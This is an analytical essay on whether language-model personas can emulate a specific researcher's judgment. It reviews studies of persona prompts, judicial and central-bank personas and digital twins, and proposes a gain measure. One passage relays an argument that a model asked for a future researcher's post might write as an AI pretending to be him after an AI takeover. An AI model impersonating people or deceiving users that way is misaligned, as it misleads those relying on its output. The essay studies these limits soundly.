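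This is strong evidence that a demographic description helps little, but weaker evidence that a model can't emulate a well-documented individual. A person's age and nationality are poor guides to how she weighs evidence. The models could also see her earlier responses in the same experiment, which may have been more informative than the interview. Binz and colleagues report testing base and instruction-following models, with no sign that any of them wrote a reasoning trace. A reasoning model that worked through a hundred of Dr Adler's past decisions and her notes on them would have far more information about her.

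Such a model would still need a demanding test. If Dr Adler agrees with most chemists on 90 percent of questions, a model that ignores her and always gives the usual answer will match her 90 percent of the time. Her own judgment shows in the other 10 percent, where a model trained to find the best answer is most likely to replace her choice with its own.

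## What does a persona confined to the answer mean for emulating someone's judgment?

Few people do research on AI alignment, and some of those who want it to go faster have proposed using language models to stand in for particular researchers. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as a "poor-man's version of mind uploading". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies alignment. The post proposes collecting everything a researcher has ever written, fine-tuning the best available language model on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. It suggests asking the resulting model to look for flaws in research plans, or to explain why a newcomer's simple solution to alignment would go wrong.

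The post also offers a starting prompt that has the model imagine being the world's top alignment expert. This expert agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on alignment, that misaligned AI could threaten the whole world. Many researchers would fit that description.

In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth calls simulating researchers the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". The argument for it is that simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones and could work faster. But a language model predicts text, so if asked for a johnswentworth post from 2050, it would produce whatever it predicts would be published under that name in 2050. If the model predicts that AI will have taken over by then, the most likely author is an AI pretending to be johnswentworth. A post from next year would be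 safer to request but less useful, because it would be closer to what johnswentworth has already written. johnswentworth measures the help humanity needs in bits, each of which doubles the chance of success. A 1-in-32 chance of survival calls for five bits, and imitation can supply only a limited number.

These problems arise even if the model imitates the researcher's thinking well. If it imitates only the prose, the simple argument fails sooner, because research the model plans itself could be better or worse than the researcher's.

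### Borrowed judgment

The worry about a persona confined to the answer can be set out as an argument:

1. Much of a researcher's value lies in which problems she picks, what she doubts and when she stops.
2. A reasoning model that plays her makes those choices in its trace.
3. The trace is persona-blind, so the model makes the choices as it would without her.
4. The emulation therefore returns the model's judgment in the researcher's prose.

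A user who consults both the model and the emulation is then likely to mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Take the battery coating again. Suppose the user starts out undecided, at 50 percent, and thinks that the model and Dr Adler, the cautious chemist, are each right 70 percent of the time. If both recommend building on the result, and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is

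0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

If "Dr Adler" is only the model's opinion reworded, the chance is still 70 percent. With a panel of ten emulated chemists who all agree, the same calculation gives more than 99.9 percent, but the true figure is still 70 percent. Even a faithful Dr Adler wouldn't be fully independent of the model, since both rely on the same reading of the data and would share any misunderstanding of the controls.

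A researcher's sense of direction matters more in some research than in other research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and the researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. When a benchmark can quickly separate good ideas from bad, a particular researcher's sense of direction may add little. But people chose the failures and the benchmarks before the agents began. Emulating someone's judgment is more attractive for choices like these, where no benchmark scores the options.

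The claim that the model makes these choices in its trace is also only partly right. On some tasks, models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, and a yes-or-no question about a battery coating could be one of them. But a research project doesn't come with a fixed set of answers, so the model has to think of things to try, drop some, and decide when it has enough. An agent working for days would do this across many traces. Even if the model does decide early, that decision can ignore the persona as easily as a later one.

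Everything else depends on the remaining claim, that the trace is persona-blind. No one has measured how often this is true, and we can't tell from the voice a trace is written in.

### The biographer

A good biographer can often predict what her subject would have said about a new law or a rival's book without thinking in his voice, because she knows what he cared about, what he had read and whom he distrusted. This seems to be the best reply to the worry. If a model can do the same, reasoning about the character is enough, and it doesn't matter to the user whether the "I" in the trace is the character or the model.

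There is some reason to think that models can represent a character's mind from the outside. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model has David give her a lukewarm reference. To write that, it had to represent both that David wanted the job and that Linda didn't know, and it did so as the narrator rather than as either character.

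However, David's dilemma is familiar and has two obvious options. The biographer is in the same position when she predicts a verdict, because she already has the question and a record of her subject's verdicts on similar ones. Producing his next idea is much harder. In 1910, someone who knew Einstein's work well might have predicted his opinion of a rival's theory, but couldn't have written down general relativity.

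Suppose a model lists ten possible experiments and then picks the one it thinks Dr Adler would choose. If her own next experiment is on the list 30 percent of the time, and the model picks it 80 percent of the time when it is there, the model proposes her experiment 0.30 × 0.80 = 24 percent of the time. Perfect knowledge of her preferences would raise this only to 30 percent, because in the other 70 percent of cases the model didn't think of the experiment she would have chosen.

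In-character reasoning wouldn't obviously close that gap. It might raise things that a detached analysis misses, such as an old failure that still bothers her, but only if the model knows about the failure and knows enough chemistry to see what follows from it. So the counter-reply does show a limit on what a biographer can do, but it gives little support to the idea that the model should think in the first person.

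It may also set the standard too high. Dr Adler's closest colleague probably couldn't predict her next idea either. Many users would be satisfied with an idea she would consider worth pursuing, and a biographer who is also a competent chemist could supply that.

Researchers have started to build tests of this harder task. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models share the research taste of human researchers. The model is given a researcher's profile and papers from one research community, and must propose one specific idea that an experiment could refute. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a model plays a named US Supreme Court justice during a hearing and must produce the justice's next remark or question. This comes close to testing whether the model can predict what the justice would doubt.

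*MirrorMind* (2025) covers more people, with 200 scientists in its Sci-Twin benchmark and 30 to 60 publications for each. Eight questions per scientist are about the facts of their research, and eight compare the model's behaviour with the scientist's actual choices.

A good score on such tests may need little insight, though. The task in *PreScience* (2026) is to predict a future paper's key references from only its authors and the date. The prompt given to the model describes scientists' habit of repeatedly citing references from their earlier papers as the key signal. A program that copied old reference lists would therefore get some answers right without any information about why the scientist valued those papers, and it would do worst when the scientist turned to something new.

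### Would thinking as the researcher make the model worse at research?

A model that reasons as Dr Adler might leave out techniques she never learned and repeat her mistakes. That would be faithful to her, but most people who want her judgment about a coating would be happy to combine her standards with the model's arithmetic.

Nobody seems to have tested in-character reasoning traces on hard technical problems. The nearest evidence is about persona prompts in general, and Kassis (2026, *mimeo*) summarises it as mixed. In one study of 162 personas and four model families, adding a persona didn't reliably improve accuracy. In another, with nine models and 27 tasks, expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details about the persona had strong effects. In a third, expert personas reduced accuracy. Most of these personas were just a name and a role, and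 the studies varied the prompt without checking whether the reasoning changed.

Kwon and colleagues' model became less accurate when they trained it to obey format rules in its trace, which is another reason for caution. A persona is much less artificial than a format rule such as a ban on commas, but training a model to follow either in its trace changes reasoning that developers had tuned to reach right answers.

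The model could avoid much of this loss by separating the calculation from the judgment. It can check the statistics of the three battery cells in its default voice, and apply Dr Adler's rule only when it asks whether three cells from one laboratory are enough. Here again, the model is reasoning about the character. The separation is incomplete, because deciding which statistics to check already takes judgment, and Dr Adler might have started with the supplier of the coating. To measure how the voice affects performance, researchers could give a model the same hard problems under three instructions: no persona, reason about Dr Adler, and reason as Dr Adler.

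### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), the best-known attempt to copy a living thinker with a language model, tested whether readers could tell the model's prose from Daniel Dennett's. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and kept its four answers to each without picking the best. They then asked 425 participants to find Dennett's answer among the five.

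The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his real answer from five options 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected 80 percent. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. If we assume an expert either recognises the real answer or guesses among all five, the experts recognised it in only 39 percent of cases, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 ≈ 0.51.

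This result is impressive for prose but is weaker evidence about judgment, because nobody scored whether the model took the same position as Dennett. Some experts would presumably have rejected an answer that contradicted his views. But they could also have rejected an answer that agreed with him because of a clumsy sentence, or accepted one that got his view slightly wrong but imitated his manner well. Dennett had also written about philosophical questions for decades, and the model was trained on his books. GPT-3 wrote no reasoning trace, so the study provides no evidence about where a persona enters a reasoning model.

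### Scoring likeness apart from decisions

*A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) builds personas of 17 of the 19 officials on the committee that sets US interest rates. Each persona is GPT-4o mini, a small model without reasoning training, prompted with a biography and up to five of the official's past statements.

With three statements in the prompt, the personas were good likenesses. A simple classifier identified the official a reply was meant to imitate 48 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. Another classifier scored 0.23 at separating the personas' sentences from real ones, where 0 means it can't tell them apart and 1 means it always can. It scored 0.15 at separating two samples of the same official's real sentences.

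Helm and Dassori then used the replies to rank the officials from most inclined to raise rates to most inclined to cut them. The ranking put about 82 percent of pairs of officials in the order that matches their reputations, for a Kendall's τ of 0.63 (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). But ranking the officials by an average of everything each had said, with no persona, also scored 0.63, so for a fixed ranking like this one, the persona added nothing beyond the officials' record.

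The personas did better when the prompt also described the state of the economy. An index built from all the personas predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates with 69 percent accuracy, compared with a base rate of 47 percent. This result is for the committee as a whole and doesn't show that any one persona votes like its official.

In an earlier project, *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and McGuinness (2025) modeled individual members. They gave models access to members' tweets, had the models write new ones, and used these to predict roll-call votes. Party membership alone predicts a large share of those votes, so evidence that a model captures a particular member would have to come from votes where she breaks with her party. Helm and colleagues also estimate how likely each member is to do that.

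### A file about an expert

Kassis distinguishes three effects that a file about a named expert can have on an agent. It can give the agent information, make its answers recognisable, or change what it decides. The program mimeo searches for a person's public work, checks the quotations it extracts, and writes several pages on how the person thinks. Kassis gave such files for four experts to a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.

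| Test | With the sourced file | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling obscure positions the expert had taken | 20 of 20 | At most 10 from the model's memory; 15–17 with keyword search |
| Judges name the expert from short advice | 78% | 25% by chance |
| The same, with about 7,000 characters of task material added | 55% | 25% by chance |
| Judges name the expert from engineering work | 25–31% | 25% by chance |
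| Applying the expert's principles to new scenarios | 94–100% | 94–100% with no file |

The persona became harder to recognise in the agent's answers as the agent had more technical material to deal with. If the same happens to a researcher's values, the emulation would be least like her on the detailed problems for which someone is most likely to want her judgment. But the persona may have been harder to recognise because an engineer's bug list leaves little room for personality, whoever writes it.

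The experiment can't show whether the file transfers the expert's judgment. The plain agent already almost always gave the recommendation that the expert's principles called for, so even a perfect transfer could have raised the score by only a few points. Kassis recommends testing decisions where the expert's documented view differs from the model's default, with raters who know the expert's work.

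Personas written from the model's memory did some harm. When asked about the expert's 20 obscure positions, agents with these personas attributed a different position to her in one to four answers, depending on the persona and the grader. The plain agent never did this. A persona without sources can therefore lead a model to give a confident wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know what the expert thinks.

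Judge models also can't settle the question by rating how much an answer sounds like the expert. Kassis asked four judge models to compare the same 112 pairs of answers. Two significantly preferred answers based on a stereotype of the expert, and the other two found no difference. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar failure with simulated patients. Language models rated a patient played by unconstrained GPT-4 as more faithful than one built for the purpose, but human experts rated the purpose-built patient as more faithful.

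### Predicting a judge's dissents

The most informative test so far hides the person's name and voice. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked ten recent models to predict how US Supreme Court justices had answered the main question in 110 cases. Every case had one majority opinion and one dissent, which gave opposite answers. For each justice, they had models read the justice's earlier opinions and score them on 14 tendencies, such as whether the justice leaned towards natural law or towards legal positivism, the view that law depends on what authorities have laid down. The predicting model saw the facts, the question and this profile, but not the justice's name or which side the justice had taken.

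In a control condition, the models got no profile, so they had the same information about the majority's author and the dissenter. Any answer was therefore right for one and wrong for the other, and accuracy had to be 50 percent.

| Average of ten models | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Justice wrote for the majority | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Justice dissented | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Overall | 50.0% | 61.7% |

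This is good evidence for the biographer reply. Giving the models a list of tendencies, without a name to recognise or a voice to imitate, changed many of their predictions and improved them overall, so these models were not always persona-blind.

The dissents also show the problem most clearly. In a dissent, a justice's judgment departs from the answer the models give by default, yet the models gave that default answer in nearly 60 percent of dissents. Only two of the ten models predicted more than half of the dissents correctly. The gain in overall accuracy also varied widely, from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so models differ a good deal in how well they can use a description of someone.

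The models may default to the majority's answer for reasons other than their own opinion of the law. With no profile, it is the sensible guess because most justices gave it. The models may also have remembered how some of these published cases ended. Either reason would make the default hard to change, but neither would be present in the same form in an actual emulation, where, for example, Dr Adler's opinion of a new coating isn't in any model's training data.

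### How much does the persona add?

A high rate of agreement with a person can be weak evidence that a model is emulating their judgment. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models without any persona agreed at similar rates with Supreme Court justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, because so many cases end in nearly unanimous decisions. If an emulation of one justice were tested on ordinary cases, most of its agreement with that justice would occur even without the persona.

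A fairer measure subtracts it. Let A₁ be the model's agreement with the person when it has the persona, A₀ the same model's agreement on the same questions without the persona, and R the person's agreement with herself when she answers the questions again later. Then

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (R − A₀)

The numerator is how much the persona improves the prediction, and the denominator is the most we could expect it to, since we can hardly expect a model to predict her answers better than her own earlier answers do. A persona that adds nothing scores 0, one that predicts her as well as her earlier answers do scores 1, and one that makes the prediction worse scores below 0.

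Suppose the model agrees with Dr Adler on 65 percent of questions when it plays her and on 60 percent when it doesn't, and she agrees with her own earlier answers 85 percent of the time. Then

G = (65 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.20

These figures are invented, but many people would trust an emulation like this one. It agrees with her about two times in three, and readers might accept its prose as hers nine times in ten, yet it captures only a fifth of what distinguishes her judgment from the model's.

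Published results often leave out A₀. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions and built a "digital twin" of each person from them. The twins predicted 71.72 percent of answers on 17 tasks, which was 87.67 percent of the accuracy people achieved in matching their own answers on a retest. This implies a retest figure of about 82 percent. The paper compared the twins with random guessing, not with a model that knew nothing about the individual, and the value of G depends heavily on what such a model would have scored.

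| Agreement without the persona (assumed) | G |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.15 |

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives reason to suspect that the baseline can be high. It tested how well models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people, and found that a low average error was not evidence that a model had captured the individual. In many set-ups, the models' answers stayed close to the average person's scores or to the model's default guess. Such answers produce small errors for most people, who score near the average, but not for people with unusually high or low scores.

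For the justices, the baseline is fixed at 50 percent, but R is unknown because a justice can't decide the same case twice without remembering the first time. If R were 100 percent, the average model's G would be 0.23 and the best model's would be 0.42. If R were 90 percent, they would be 0.29 and 0.53.

### Using the measure

A test should include both questions on which Dr Adler and the model disagree and questions on which they agree, and report the two separately. Her judgment shows in the disagreements, but on yes-or-no questions a model could get all of those right by reversing its usual answers. In the example above, the model without a persona agrees with her on 60 questions out of 100. With the persona, it might get 12 of the other 40 right and lose 7 of the 60, for a total of 65. Testing only the 40 would show a rise from 0 to 30 percent and miss the 7 losses. Zheng and colleagues'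 models also gained on dissents and lost on majority opinions.

It should also include many of these questions. With 200 questions and the same proportions of gains and losses, the five-point improvement has a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points. Even if the 25-point gap below the line were known exactly, the true value of G could be from about −0.04 to 0.44.

The choice of baseline also matters. If A₀ comes from the model's own opinion, G reflects everything that makes Dr Adler unlike the model, including traits she shares with every careful chemist. Replacing A₀ with the score of a generic "cautious chemist" persona would show how much of the emulation is specific to her. The prompt in *Project MIRI as a Service* describes no one in particular, so it would probably do fairly well against the first baseline and badly against the second.

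None of this is difficult to arrange for a living person. A commenter on that post suggested comparing the emulation's answers with the researcher's own and having her rate how well it substitutes for her. The researcher should answer before she sees the model's reply, because a persuasive paragraph in her style could easily lead her to agree with it.

G measures only verdicts, so it can't show whether the model had the emulated person's reasons, or whether the persona influenced the verdicts through the trace or directly from the prompt. Testing that would require the trace-swap experiment and cases in which different reasons lead to different choices. G also provides no information about options the model never considered. Kassis suggests that, if an expert agreed, an agent could follow her work for months and ask about decisions while she still remembers the circumstances. Researchers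 would hold back later cases, then compare what she and the agent noticed in each one, when they stopped looking, and what they chose.
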